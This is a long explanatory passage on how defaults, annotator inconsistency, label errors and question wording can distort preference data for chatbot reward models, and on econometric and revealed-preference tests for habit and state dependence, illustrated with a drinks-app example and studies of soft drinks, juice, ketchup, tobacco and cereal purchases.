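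Training a chatbot on the scores can magnify a shift as small as 0.12. Developers usually add a penalty of strength λ for moving away from the original chatbot. In the ideal case, the shift multiplies the odds of the favored response by e^(0.12/λ). If λ is 0.1, the odds more than triple.

Hiring more annotators does not average out an influence they share. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation does not change the average shift, but a team that ignores the correlation will be far too confident in its estimate.

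Engineers usually test a reward model on choices they held out of training. In the default example, a model with a gap of 0.78 predicts A every time and gets 68.5% of the held-out choices right. A model with a gap of zero matches the users' prior preferences exactly but does no better than chance, at 50%. A team that picks the more accurate model therefore picks the one that has learned the default's effect. The team would see the problem only if it tested that model on users whose default had been B, where its accuracy would be 26.9%. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk make the same point about annotators. If the held-out labels come from people under the same influence, agreement with those labels can't reveal that influence.

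### Swapped choices and corrupted labels

Annotators don't reliably notice when a label misstates what they chose. Wu had 50 people on the research platform Prolific each compare 20 pairs of chatbot responses. On four of the 20 trials, Wu asked them to justify their choice but showed them the response they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none.

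This result means that if a preference label were reversed, by a software fault for example, the annotator would probably not object even if she saw the reversed label. It doesn't mean that 91% of preference labels are wrong, because Wu created the swaps, and ordinary annotation platforms do not secretly exchange people's answers.

Wu's experiment also does not show that the annotators' preferences changed, because it never asked them to choose between the same responses again, as Johansson and colleagues did with faces. The reasons people gave suggest that many still had their original choice in mind. In 34.5% of the swapped trials, the justification matched the response the person had chosen, even though the other one was on the screen. In 21%, it drew on the swapped response. Another 35.5% were too vague to match either, and the remaining 9% were the swaps people noticed. Wu cites earlier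 work to argue that choice blindness changes preferences, but acknowledges that this experiment did not follow preferences over time.

In a separate experiment, Wu tested how wrong labels affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in 160,800 pairs of chatbot responses from a public Anthropic dataset, trained models of two sizes on them, and tested the models on 8,552 pairs with unaltered labels. Wu measured the strength of the reward signal as the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses. The gap fell by half when 16.3% of the training labels were wrong for the model with 86 million parameters, and when 32.6% were wrong for the model with 2 billion.

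Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher, hardly moved at first. In the smaller model, it changed as follows:

| Labels reversed | Fall in pairwise accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

A calculation helps explain why the two measures differ. Suppose people prefer A to B with a preference gap of 1.0, and choose A 73.1% of the time. If 30% of the labels are reversed at random, A's recorded share falls to 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.269, or 59.2%, and the fitted gap shrinks by almost two-thirds, to 0.37. A still has the higher score, so a measure that counts only which option wins doesn't change.

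The smaller gaps mattered when Wu used the scores to select responses. For each of 200 prompts, Wu generated 64 responses and picked the one with the highest score. According to a model trained on the original labels, the picks improved less as the share of reversed labels rose, and at 50% they were no better than random responses. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as it had more responses to choose from, so a team that monitored only those scores would not have noticed the problem.

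The effect of wrong labels also depends on which ones are wrong. When Wu reversed the 30% of labels for the closest pairs, the reward signal nearly vanished, but reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. A default also most easily steers people who are choosing between nearly equal options. But Wu's thresholds of 16% and 33% are a poor guide to how much steering a reward model can tolerate, because random errors shrink a gap toward zero, whereas a default pushes choices in one direction and can create a gap where there was none. The labels in the default example also contain no errors, since each user did choose the drink in the log.

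### Answers that change without steering

People also change their answers when nobody is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as their number of dependents, years on the waiting list and past drinking. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared twice in every session. The five sessions took up to two weeks, and the analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three of them.

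On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from their most common answer, depending on the comparison. Since there were only two patients to choose from, this figure can't exceed 50%. People changed their answers more often when they found the comparison difficult, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts when two options have similar scores.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models' predictions agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). This suggests that some people's way of deciding changed over the two weeks, on top of random variation in their answers. Some came to rely more on the features they cared about most, while others kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

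These changes made people harder to predict. With a separate reward model for each person, the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both less stable than average had error rates 16 percentage points higher than the 147 who were more stable on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's answers, the difference was 5 points. Some of this is unavoidable, since no model can consistently predict someone who answers the same question in different ways. But for three of the four sessions that Keswani and colleagues used for training, the less stable group's errors also grew as more time passed after training, which random inconsistency alone would not cause.

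Testing a reward model on later choices can therefore detect some changes that a random held-out sample would miss, but not what caused them. Keswani and colleagues note that someone who uses fewer features in later sessions may be tired or may have worked out what she really cares about, and conclude that we can't tell which from her choices alone. A later test can also miss steering entirely. If the default in the drinks app stays at 90% A, this month's model will still predict next month's choices.

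The study provides a rough baseline for the office workers. People changed a noticeable share of their answers within two weeks without any promotion, so a worker who orders tea in January and coffee in March may have switched without the app's influence. The study asked for moral judgments about strangers, though, and a familiar choice between coffee and tea may be more stable.

### Answers that change with the question

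The way annotators are asked for their preferences can also change their answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues deliberately tried to get people to express preferences the way a learning algorithm assumes they do, without changing what those people value.

Participants compared short routes taken by a delivery vehicle on a grid. Everyone first learned the same scoring rules, such as losing a point for each move and gaining 50 for reaching the destination. A person who knows these rules can still judge a route either by the total points it collects, called partial return, or by how far its moves fall short of the best possible ones, called regret. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from its destination may do better on partial return and worse on regret.

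The researchers tried three ways of steering people toward one of these standards:

| What they changed | People per group | Shift toward partial return | Shift toward regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant number beside each route | 39 to 43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to apply the standard | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people on one game, then tested them on another | 10 | Yes | No |
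| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, but small | Not reliable |

In the last row, the control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" The other groups were asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" or reflected "better decision-making." In a further experiment, where the game involved chance, a question designed to move people toward a third standard reliably moved them toward regret instead. The wording of a question can therefore affect answers in ways its designers didn't intend.

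Most of these groups were very small. The statistical tests compared individual labels, about 50 from each person, so they may overstate how certain the results are. The experiment with displayed numbers had more people and is the strongest evidence, but a real annotation platform couldn't copy it because its operators don't know people's true rewards. The researchers taught everyone the same rules to keep the underlying reward fixed, but they couldn't directly observe whether it stayed fixed.

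Labels for a reward model may change because annotators are answering a different question, even though they value the same things as before and are not making random errors. Ghafouri and colleagues found a related problem in harm ratings. When the same person rated two prompts with the same meaning but different wording, the ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100 in 16.7% of cases. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

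People can also answer differently when they know what their answers are for. In *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), people played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Across five studies, people who knew their behavior would train an AI changed it to teach the AI the behavior they wanted. GovTech reports that these changes could last and form new habits. If so, annotation can itself affect later choices. Even a lasting change in how people respond to offers wouldn't show that their underlying preferences about money or fairness had changed.

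### What the team needs to have logged

Since the scores do not preserve this history, any later test depends on the raw log. Before choosing a test, the team should check whether its data contain these five fields:

| Field | What to record | What is impossible without it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The date and time of each choice | Putting choices in order, or comparing them before and after a change to the app |
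| Person | A code that stays the same for each user or annotator | Following one person's choices, or separating lasting taste from the effect of earlier choices |
| Options shown | Every available option, with its position and price | Knowing what the person turned down |
| Default | What the app had preselected, how it picked that option, and whether the person changed it | Separating free choices from accepted defaults |
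| Earlier choices | What the person chose before the promotion, including outside the app if possible | Estimating the preference she started with |

A row in the drinks log might contain only a worker's code, a time and the word "coffee." The team can use the code and the time to reconstruct her earlier orders, but only back to the day the app launched. If the promotion began that day, the log has none of her choices from before the promotion. The row also doesn't show whether tea was available or whether the app had filled in coffee for her. If everyone saw the same screen, the team may be able to recover prices and layouts from old versions of the app. If the app personalized the screen, the team would need a record, made at the time, of what she saw.

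Datasets of chatbot comparisons often have larger gaps. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, these datasets typically contain the prompt, the two responses and the label. Many include times, but codes for individual annotators are less reliable, and the datasets usually don't record what an annotator had seen earlier, how long she had been working or which other tasks she had done. Ghafouri and colleagues note that datasets more widely used than their two lack the repeated items, variations in wording or timing information needed to check whether annotators answer consistently.

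A team that is still collecting data can fix much of this with little extra work. It can repeat a few comparisons for each person, both on the same day and weeks later, to see how much answers vary before attributing a change to the app. It should save the exact wording of the question and any training that annotators received, since either can change their answers. It can assign some defaults at random and record the probability of each. In the example, that would let the team compare users who started with A and users who started with B, and find that neither group had preferred its drink before the app supplied it.

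## Testing the order of repeated choices

Many companies never assigned their defaults at random but still have a dated record of what each person chose. The order of those choices can help show whether one choice affects the next. If drinking coffee on Monday makes a worker more likely to choose it over tea on Tuesday, her coffees will tend to come in runs. If she has a fixed taste and ignores what she had the day before, her coffees and teas will fall in random order.

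Keane (2013), in *Panel Data Discrete Choice Models of Consumer Demand*, explains that James Heckman's 1981 work on employment led economists to distinguish three reasons why people repeat their choices. Their tastes may differ in lasting ways (heterogeneity), their tastes may shift temporarily, or the earlier choice may affect the later one (state dependence). An analyst who doesn't account for the first two will mistake them for the third, an error Heckman called spurious state dependence.

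### Two worlds with the same repeat rate

Suppose the workers in an office choose every day between drinks A and B. In World 1, half choose A 80% of the time and half choose it 20% of the time, and yesterday's drink has no effect on today's. In World 2, the workers are all alike, and each repeats her last choice 68% of the time.

A's share is 50% in both worlds, and so is the repeat rate of 68%. In World 1, a worker who picks A 80% of the time makes the same choice twice running with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same sum applies to a worker who picks it 20% of the time. With two choices per person, the team would see these frequencies:

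| Two choices | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| AB | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BA | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| BB | 0.34 | 0.34 |

Two choices from each of a million workers would not be enough to tell World 1 from World 2. But if the company promoted A by giving it to everyone for one day, A's share the next day would be 50% in World 1 and 68% in World 2.

### What a third choice adds

| Three choices | World 1 | World 2 |
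|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.260 | 0.231 |
| AAB | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| ABA | 0.080 | 0.051 |
| BAA | 0.080 | 0.109 |

In World 1, the probability of AAB is 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.080. ABA and BAA have the same probability, because rearranging the letters only changes the order of multiplication. In World 2, ABA requires two switches and has probability 0.5 × 0.32 × 0.32 = 0.051, while AAB and BAA are more likely because they require only one. *Stochastic Potential Choices and Outcomes* (De Paula and Tamer, 2026) makes the general point that repeated choices, unlike a single choice per person, let researchers test whether each person has a stable probability of choosing an option, as in World 1.

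Real offices probably combine the two worlds, and then three choices can show whether there is state dependence but not how strong it is. For a worker who starts with A,

P(AAB) / P(ABA) = P(A after A) / P(A after B)

This ratio is 1 for anyone whose last choice has no effect, whatever her taste. If the last choice does have an effect, the ratio also depends on taste. In World 2 it is 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. Someone who likes A much more might choose it 90% of the time after B and 97.6% after A. Her last choice multiplies her odds of choosing A by 4.5, as in World 2, but her ratio is only 1.08.

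### Why four choices are enough

To measure the effect, economists give each person a fixed effect, a separate constant that stands for her stable taste:

log odds of choosing A = a + g × (1 if her last choice was A, 0 if it was B)

Here a is the fixed effect and g is the state dependence. In World 1, g is zero, and a is +1.39 for half the workers and −1.39 for the rest. In World 2, g is 1.51 for everyone. (In the earlier default example, where the last drink gained 1.0 in utility, g would be 2, because having had A rather than B both adds 1.0 to A and takes 1.0 away from B.)

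The team can now compare people who chose AABB with people who chose ABAB:

| Choice | AABB | ABAB |
|---|---|---|
| Second | A after A | B after A |
| Third | B after A | A after B |
| Fourth | B after B | B after A |

"B after A" appears at least once in each column, so one of them cancels. What remains is

P(AABB) / P(ABAB) = [P(A after A) / P(B after A)] × [P(B after B) / P(A after B)] = e^(a+g) × e^(−a) = e^g

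The taste a has dropped out because both sequences contain two As and two Bs, and in both the worker makes two choices after an A and one after a B. A liking for A therefore changes both probabilities by the same factor. The first choice may depend on her taste and on years of earlier drinks, but it also cancels because it is A in both sequences. The sequences differ only in how often she repeats her previous choice, which is twice in AABB and never in ABAB.

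In World 1, AABB and ABAB each have probability 0.0256, so the odds are 1 and g is zero. In World 2, AABB has probability 0.0740 and ABAB has probability 0.0164, so the odds are 4.5 and g, the natural log of the odds, is 1.51. The worker with the strong taste for A also has odds of 4.5, although she very rarely produces either sequence.

A moderate amount of data is enough if people switch fairly often. The team can also count BBAA and BABA, which give the same ratio. Among 1,000 workers in World 2, about 148 would choose AABB or BBAA and 33 would choose ABAB or BABA, which gives a 95% confidence interval for g of roughly 1.1 to 1.9. In World 1, there would be about 51 of each, and the interval would run from −0.4 to 0.4. Only 18% of workers in World 2 and 10% in World 1 contribute to the estimate. Someone who orders coffee every day contributes nothing, because her record looks the same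 whether she loves coffee or is stuck in a routine.

The estimate is also a net figure across people. Some people alternate between coffee and tea for variety, and their negative g can hide the positive g of colleagues who are forming a habit.

### Soft drinks, with many options and changing prices

The same cancellation works with more than two options, each with its own taste term for each person, because any rearrangement of a person's purchases contains the same options. But the simple comparison fails when prices change. If the app discounts A on Tuesday, a worker may choose AABB rather than ABAB because of the discount. An older method, published by Bo Honoré and Ekaterini Kyriazidou in 2000, avoids this problem by using people who faced the same prices on two successive occasions, but very few people do when prices change continually.

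*Dynamic Panel Multinomial Logit Models* (Dano, Honoré and Weidner, 2026) presents a way to use the other records. In its simplest form, the method compares the probability of a record of four successive purchases with the probability of the same record with the second and third purchases swapped. The prices are also rearranged, so that each week's prices still follow the same previous purchase. Stable tastes then cancel from the ratio of the two probabilities, which depends only on prices and state dependence. Like the two-drink test, the method needs at least four purchases per household.

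They applied it to 47,933 soft-drink purchases that 8,100 American households made in 2019, sorted into five categories. Households bought the same category as last time in 59% of cases. The estimates below come from households with at least four purchases:

| Category | State dependence, ignoring differences in taste | With fixed effects | Standard error with fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cola | 1.52 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
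| Root beer or ginger | 1.61 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| Citrus | 1.54 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| Unique flavor | 2.52 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
| Other | 1.64 | 0.08 | 0.07 |

Each number is the gain in an option's utility from having bought it last time, and g for a pair of options is the sum of their two numbers. With fixed effects, g for cola and root beer is 0.30, so at constant prices the sequence cola, cola, root beer, root beer should be about 1.4 times as common as cola, root beer, cola, root beer. In the model without fixed effects, which ignores taste, g is 3.13 and the ratio would be 23.

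If a household would otherwise have an even chance of buying cola, having bought it last time raises the chance to 53%. In a model that ignores differences in taste, the chance rises to 82%. The estimated effect of price is nearly the same in both models, which suggests that ignoring taste mainly distorts the estimate of state dependence. Dano and colleagues call the effect that remains after accounting for taste modest, and for citrus and "other" drinks it is indistinguishable from zero.

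Choosing between coffee and tea is similar to choosing between cola and citrus, so these results are a reasonable starting point for the drinks app. They suggest that most of the repetition in its log reflects stable taste.

### Price cuts on juice and margarine

A discount can also prompt people to change what they buy. *State Dependence and Alternative Explanations for Consumer Inertia* (Dubé, Hitsch and Rossi, 2009) uses 1990s purchase records from 355 households that bought refrigerated orange juice and 429 that bought margarine. A household that normally buys Tropicana may switch to Minute Maid in a week when Minute Maid is discounted. If it keeps buying Minute Maid after the price returns to normal, the first purchase may have affected its later choices.

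After buying Minute Maid at a discount, households chose it again 74% of the time, although it made up 43% of purchases. The earlier purchase may not explain this gap, because people who buy a brand at a discount probably already liked it more than average. Suppose a discount in World 1 raises the chance of choosing A from 80% to 90% in one half of the office and from 20% to 36% in the other. Of the workers who buy A that day, 63% will choose it again at the normal price, compared with 50% of all workers, even though past choices have no effect.

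A more useful comparison is between the repurchase rate after a discount and the overall rate. In World 1, the discount lowers the rate from 68% to 63% because it attracts people who like A less. In World 2, the rate stays at 68%. Minute Maid's rate was 74% after a discount and 78% overall, and Tropicana's was 83% and 86%. Differences in taste alone could produce drops of that size, so these rates can't show whether buying a brand also changes preferences.

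Dubé and colleagues therefore fitted a model in which households could differ in their liking for each brand, sensitivity to price and degree of state dependence. They let the distribution of tastes take almost any shape, because assuming the wrong shape can produce spurious state dependence. A single bell curve cannot represent the two groups in World 1, so assuming one could make some of their repetition look like an effect of past choices. Even with this flexible distribution, including state dependence improved the fit for both products.

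They then shuffled the order of each household's shopping trips and fitted the model again. Shuffling keeps a household's tastes but removes any effect of the last purchase. For margarine, the benefit of including state dependence disappeared. For juice, about a quarter of it remained, which may mean the model had still missed some differences in taste. A team could easily run this check on the drinks log. Shuffling would leave the repeat rate at 68% in World 1 but lower it to nearly 50% in World 2, given a long record for each worker.

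Temporary shifts in taste are harder to rule out. A household might crave one brand for a month and buy it repeatedly, without any purchase affecting the next. If so, purchases prompted by a discount should have no lasting effect, since a store's discounts don't depend on a household's cravings. Dubé and colleagues found that state dependence was about as strong after discounted purchases of juice as after other purchases, and only slightly weaker for margarine. The prices at a household's last purchase also helped predict its current choice, as they should if those prices affected what it bought then and that purchase affected what it bought next.

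Keane points out that past prices can matter even if the earlier purchase had no effect. Shoppers may judge today's price against what they paid before, use old prices to guess when the next sale will come, or take a high past price as a sign of quality. The comparison of discounted and ordinary purchases is less exposed to this problem and is the better evidence of the two.

Shoppers might also repeat a purchase because they don't bother to look at the alternatives. In-store displays make a rival brand easy to notice, so they should weaken any state dependence caused by the effort of searching. For juice, displays raised sales of the displayed brand but left state dependence almost unchanged. There were too few margarine displays to run the test.

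The last alternative explanation was that shoppers were still learning which brands they liked. If so, their last purchase should influence them less as they gain experience, and Dubé and colleagues saw little sign of this. But the households had known these brands for years before the records began. Office workers whom an app has just persuaded to try coffee are much more likely to be learning what they like, and the juice and margarine results give little reason to dismiss that possibility.

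Having bought a brand last time influenced the median household's next choice as much as a 21% discount on juice or a 28% discount on margarine. This effect is large enough to matter to a retailer but too small to make most people abandon a brand they strongly prefer.

### How much of brand loyalty is taste

In other studies of supermarket purchases, allowing for differences in taste also greatly reduces the apparent effect of past choices. Keane (1997) followed 1,150 ketchup buyers for 51 weeks. In a model that ignored differences in taste, the last purchase had the same effect as a 22.5% price cut. The effect fell to that of a 4% cut when the model allowed for these differences in detail, including tastes that change over time.

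A company that mistakes lasting taste for state dependence could pay for free samples in the false belief that people who try the product once will keep buying it. *A Framework for Investigating Habits, "The Hand of the Past," and Heterogeneity* (1996), also a study of ketchup, used a model to forecast the effect of free samples from one brand. The predicted gain in market share was 2.4 percentage points when the model left out lasting differences between households, but only 0.3 points when it included them.

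The effect of one purchase may still understate the effect of a year of them. Keane's 4% is what a single purchase adds to a running average of past purchases, and each purchase's influence fades by only about 9% with each new one. For a household that has bought nothing else for a long time, the same estimates imply an advantage of about 56 cents on a $1.20 bottle. A four-choice test that allows only for the last choice would miss most of this. But a long average of someone's purchases is also a good measure of her stable taste, so the 56-cent figure depends heavily on the model correctly separating the effect of past purchases from that taste.

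### Where the record starts

The workers were already drinking coffee and tea before the log started. Each worker's first recorded choice partly reflects her taste, and her last drink before that may be missing. Researchers often simplify by assuming either that no earlier purchase affects the first recorded one, or that the household arrived by chance at the brand it bought just before the analysis starts.

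Simonov, Dubé and colleagues (2019), in *State-Dependent Demand Estimation with Initial Conditions Correction*, tested both shortcuts on 2,000 simulated households whose true state dependence averaged 1.0:

| Purchases per household | Estimate if no earlier purchase matters | Estimate if the starting brand is due to chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.43 | 4.17 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 3.79 |
| 25 | 0.79 | 1.45 |
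| 100 | 0.96 | 1.06 |

If the researcher ignores earlier purchases, the model attributes the first choice entirely to taste and underestimates state dependence. If she treats the starting brand as random, the model attributes every later purchase of that brand to having started with it, even though many households started with it because they liked it.

The errors were just as large in real data. For the households whose margarine purchases Dubé and colleagues had studied, the shortcuts gave estimates of 0.67 and 3.10, and a corrected method gave about 1.13. Simonov and colleagues suggest using the two shortcut estimates as rough lower and upper bounds. If both are close to zero, there is probably little state dependence. They have not formally proved that the bounds always hold, and in their simulations the bounds failed when past choices made people less likely to choose the same brand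 again.

Their correction assumes that the pattern of choices had already settled when the record began. This is plausible for margarine, which people had been buying for decades, but not for a log that begins on the day an app launches a promotion. Comparing AABB with ABAB doesn't require this assumption, because the people in both groups made the same first choice.

However, the fixed effect includes every taste that was already stable when the record began, wherever it came from. Suppose the discounts turned half the office into coffee lovers by December, and the team tests orders from January onward. The workers now behave like those in World 1, and the test correctly finds that g is zero, even though their taste for coffee is an induced preference. A zero result means that recent orders are not driving current ones, but it doesn't show that the preference existed before the app unless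 the record also covers the time before the promotion.

### Tastes that drift

The four-choice test assumes that each person's taste stays the same across the four choices. Suppose instead that on any given day, each worker is either in a mood for A and chooses it 80% of the time, or in a mood for B and chooses A 20% of the time. Her mood has a 10% chance of changing between one order and the next, and her past orders have no effect on her.

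In this office, AABB has probability 0.045 and ABAB 0.031. The odds are 1.5, so the test gives g = 0.38. That is more than the 0.30 for cola and root beer, so ordinary drift could account for all of the state dependence in the soft-drink data. A heat wave, a new diet, or a colleague who makes good tea for a few weeks could have this effect on a drinks log.

Researchers can include drift in the model, as Keane did for ketchup, but they have to assume what form it takes. No statistical test can avoid assumptions of this kind. Gary Chamberlain showed in 1985 that if tastes may differ between people in any way, some distribution of tastes will reproduce the data without any state dependence. Keane accepts this limit because all causal conclusions from data require some assumptions. That seems right, but it means a team should report how its estimate changes under different assumptions about drift.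 If g falls to zero once the model includes slow drift in tastes, the team cannot conclude from the log that the orders had an effect.

### Apps that adapt to past choices

Supermarket prices suit these tests because, as Keane argues, one shopper's tastes are too small a part of total demand to affect the prices. But an app can change what it offers one person based on her earlier choices, and then the tests can fail even if her tastes never change.

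In World 1, yesterday's drink has no effect on today's taste. Suppose the app lists each worker's last drink first, and that listing A first instead of B doubles the odds that she picks A. AABB is then twice as common as ABAB, and the test gives g = 0.69. Yesterday's choice affects today's only because the app stored it and rearranged the menu. If the app always lists the last drink first, no analysis of the log can separate the effect of the last drink from the effect of the menu order.

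Many apps follow a looser rule, so the offer and the last choice sometimes differ. Shin (2026) studies this case in *Sufficient Statistics for Markovian Feedback Process and Unobserved Heterogeneity*. In the model, a person's choice depends on her stable taste, her last choice and the current offer. The offer depends on the previous offer and the previous choice, through a rule that the researcher doesn't know and that may vary by person.

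The researcher now has to cancel the unknown rule as well as the unknown taste, so she can compare only records that contain the same number of choices of A, the same number of each pairing of a choice with the next offer, and the same number of each run of offer, choice and next offer. Records that match in all these ways are equally likely whatever the effects are, so comparing them reveals nothing about the effects. Shin proves that this approach fails however long the record is. Other methods can't determine the effects exactly either, unless the researcher makes further assumptions.

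Shin proposes two assumptions that would make the comparison work again, one restricting how offers respond to past choices and one about the conditions at the start of the record. A team using either would have to show that it holds for its own app. Neither would solve the problem of drifting tastes, because the model still treats each person's taste as constant.

The drinks company has an advantage over the researcher in this model because it wrote the rule for choosing offers. If it saved the probability of every offer, given the worker's earlier choices, it can use inverse propensity scoring to weight her whole record. In the weighted data, offers no longer depend on past choices, so the company can apply the tests designed for supermarket prices. This works only if every offer had some chance of appearing after every history, as it would in an app that occasionally shuffles its menu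 at random. The estimate will be noisy if some offers were very rare.

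## Testing purchases against a single set of preferences

Tests of state dependence use the order of a worker's choices and assume a formula, usually a logit, that links her taste to what she picks. An older test from economics works without either, using prices and budgets to check whether one fixed ranking of everything she could have bought would explain all her purchases. It treats each person separately, so lasting differences in taste between people can't distort it.

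### Two purchases that contradict each other

Suppose a worker has $10 a week to spend in the drinks app, and the prices change from one week to the next.

| Week | Coffee | Tea | She buys | Cost of the other week's drinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 | $2 | 5 teas for $10 | $5 |
| 2 | $2 | $1 | 5 coffees for $10 | $5 |

In week 1, she could have bought five coffees and had $5 left for more drinks. If she prefers more to less, buying five teas instead reveals that she prefers them to five coffees. In week 2, she could have bought five teas for $5 but bought five coffees instead, which reveals the opposite, so no fixed preference explains both purchases.

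Sydney Afriat in 1967 and Hal Varian in 1982 developed this reasoning into a test for any number of goods and purchases. A bundle of goods is revealed preferred to another if the person bought it when the other cost no more. These comparisons can form chains, such as when A is revealed preferred to B and B to C. The person's record of purchases fails the test if a chain leads from A to C but she also bought C when A was strictly cheaper. Varian called the rule against such loops the generalized axiom of revealed preference.

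Afriat showed that a record passes exactly when there are numbers u and positive numbers γ that satisfy this inequality for every pair of purchases s and t:

u(s) − u(t) ≤ γ(t) × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at the prices of t)

Here u is the satisfaction a bundle gives and γ is what another dollar was worth to her at the time. In the example, the bracket is 5 − 10 = −5 for both weeks, so each bundle would have to give less satisfaction than the other. For a longer record, a computer can use linear programming to check whether suitable values of u and γ exist.

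The inequality doesn't use dates, so swapping week 1 and week 2 would give the same result. A failure therefore shows that no single ranking fits her purchases, but not which preference came first or what caused the mismatch. She may have acquired a taste for coffee, bought drinks for a visitor, or pressed the wrong button.

### Why a discount can hide a change in taste

A purchase record can pass the test even if the buyer's tastes reversed completely during the period it covers. Suppose another worker spends $20 a month, and the app discounts coffee for one month.

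| Month | Coffee | Tea | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discount | $2 | $2 | 10 teas |
| During it | $1 | $2 | 20 coffees |
| After it | $2 | $2 | 10 coffees |

An induced preference would look just like this, yet the record passes the test. After the discount, she could afford everything she could before, and more. When she bought 20 coffees, she turned down ten teas, but 20 coffees would have cost $40 in the month when she bought the tea. The last month passes too, because ten coffees and ten teas cost the same at those prices and she may be indifferent between them. Someone who cared only about the number of cups could have bought exactly these drinks.

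The test can detect her shift from tea to coffee only if coffee becomes more expensive relative to tea. Suppose coffee had come back at $2.50, tea had fallen to $1.60, and she had bought eight coffees for $20. She would have chosen the coffees when she could have bought ten teas for $16. In the month before the discount, she spent $20 on ten teas when she could have bought eight coffees for $16. The two purchases would contradict each other because each implies that she prefers what she passed up in the other.

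Even when budgets cross, only quite extreme spending produces a contradiction. With the prices in the first example, the worker fails the test only if she spends more than two-thirds of her money on the more expensive drink in both weeks. Someone who divided her money at random would fail one time in nine. Economists call the share of random spending that fails a test its power, and passing a test with low power is only weak evidence that a person has a single set of preferences.

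### Adding past consumption to the test

Crawford (2009), in *Habits Revealed*, applied the ordinary test to 2,388 Spanish households that bought tobacco, each followed for up to eight quarters. Of these households, 97.2% passed, but random spending would have failed only 3.9% of the time.

Crawford then extended the test to let last quarter's smoking affect how much a household values smoking now. In this version, the price of tobacco has two parts:

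price today = value of smoking today + value next quarter of having smoked today

If a pack of cigarettes costs $5 and smoking it will make next quarter worse by the equivalent of $2, a smoker who buys it must value it at $7 today. Nobody observes the $7 or the $2, so the test searches for any values that satisfy inequalities like Afriat's, and repeats the search for different degrees of patience.

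This test requires prices, quantities and interest rates for the same household over several consecutive periods, and the researcher must specify which goods might be habit-forming. It also assumes that people foresee future prices and can save and borrow freely. Spending must make sense across quarters as well as within each one, which makes this test much stricter than the ordinary one.

| Test | Households that pass | Random spending that fails | Passes beyond those expected from random spending (points) |
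|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test | 97.2% | 3.9% | 1.1 |
| Planning across quarters, no habits | 4.6% | 96.9% | 1.5 |
| Same, with tobacco habits lasting one quarter | 24.4% | 75.4% | −0.2 |
| Same, with tobacco habits lasting two quarters | 91.3% | 20.2% | 11.5 |
| Same, with one-quarter habits for all goods | 98.5% | 9.1% | 7.6 |

The last column is the pass rate minus the share of random spending that would also pass, a measure proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten. Allowing for tobacco habits over one quarter increases the pass rate fivefold, but random spending passes just as often. Allowing for two quarters does better, though an advantage of 11.5 points is small for a good as addictive as tobacco.

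The failures are also hard to interpret. About half of the households that failed the one-quarter version would have passed if the interest rate they faced had differed from the published average by half a percentage point or less. Inaccurate price data may have caused these failures even if the model described the households' habits well enough.

Demuynck and Verriest (2012), in *I'll never forget my first cigarette*, replaced the one or two quarters of past smoking with a stock that fades gradually, as in Becker and Murphy's model. They used 671 households from the same survey that had bought tobacco in all eight quarters. Of these, 52.6% fit the fading-stock model, 15 percentage points more than random spending would. The model with two quarters of habit fit 94% of households, but it fit random spending slightly more often, so the advantage in Crawford's larger sample did not reappear.

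A lasting stock therefore describes these smokers better than a short memory does. This result depends on some guesswork, because the survey did not record how much anyone had smoked before it began, so Demuynck and Verriest had to estimate each household's starting stock from its first purchases. When they also allowed for limits on borrowing, the pass rate rose to 86.9%, but the advantage over random spending fell to 8 points.

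### Habits for sugar and salt

People may get used to a feature that many products share. Someone who switches between sweet cereals might have a habit for sugar but not for any one brand. Auer (2026), in *When Does Static Willingness to Pay Mislead?*, extended Crawford's test to such features. This extension could matter for chatbots, since a user rarely gets the same reply twice but may get used to flattery or long answers.

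Auer studied cereal purchases by 2,282 American households and described each cereal by 23 characteristics, including sugar, sodium, fiber and brand. The test first checks whether the prices a household paid can be broken down into values for these characteristics. A household fails if it paid different prices for two boxes with identical characteristics. The test then checks whether the household's purchases are consistent with stable preferences at those values.

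When the model included habits for sugar and sodium, 54.69% of households passed, compared with 52.37% without habits. The difference is 53 households, which passed only when the model included habits. The model without habits is a special case of the model with them, so adding habits can never make a household fail. Any difference therefore had to be in this direction, although Auer reports that a split this one-sided would almost never occur by chance.

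Most of the failures came from the price check, which habits do not affect. For households that passed it, Auer used an efficiency index to measure how close their purchases came to being consistent. The index is the fraction to which budgets must shrink before the contradictions disappear. For the worker who bought five teas and then five coffees, it is 0.5, because each rejected bundle cost half her budget. Most cereal households scored close to 1 whether or not the test allowed for habits, though somewhat closer when it did. Randomly altered versions of their purchases also scored close to 1, so the test could hardly have detected a habit in these data. Auer therefore does not claim that the households had strong habits for sugar or sodium.

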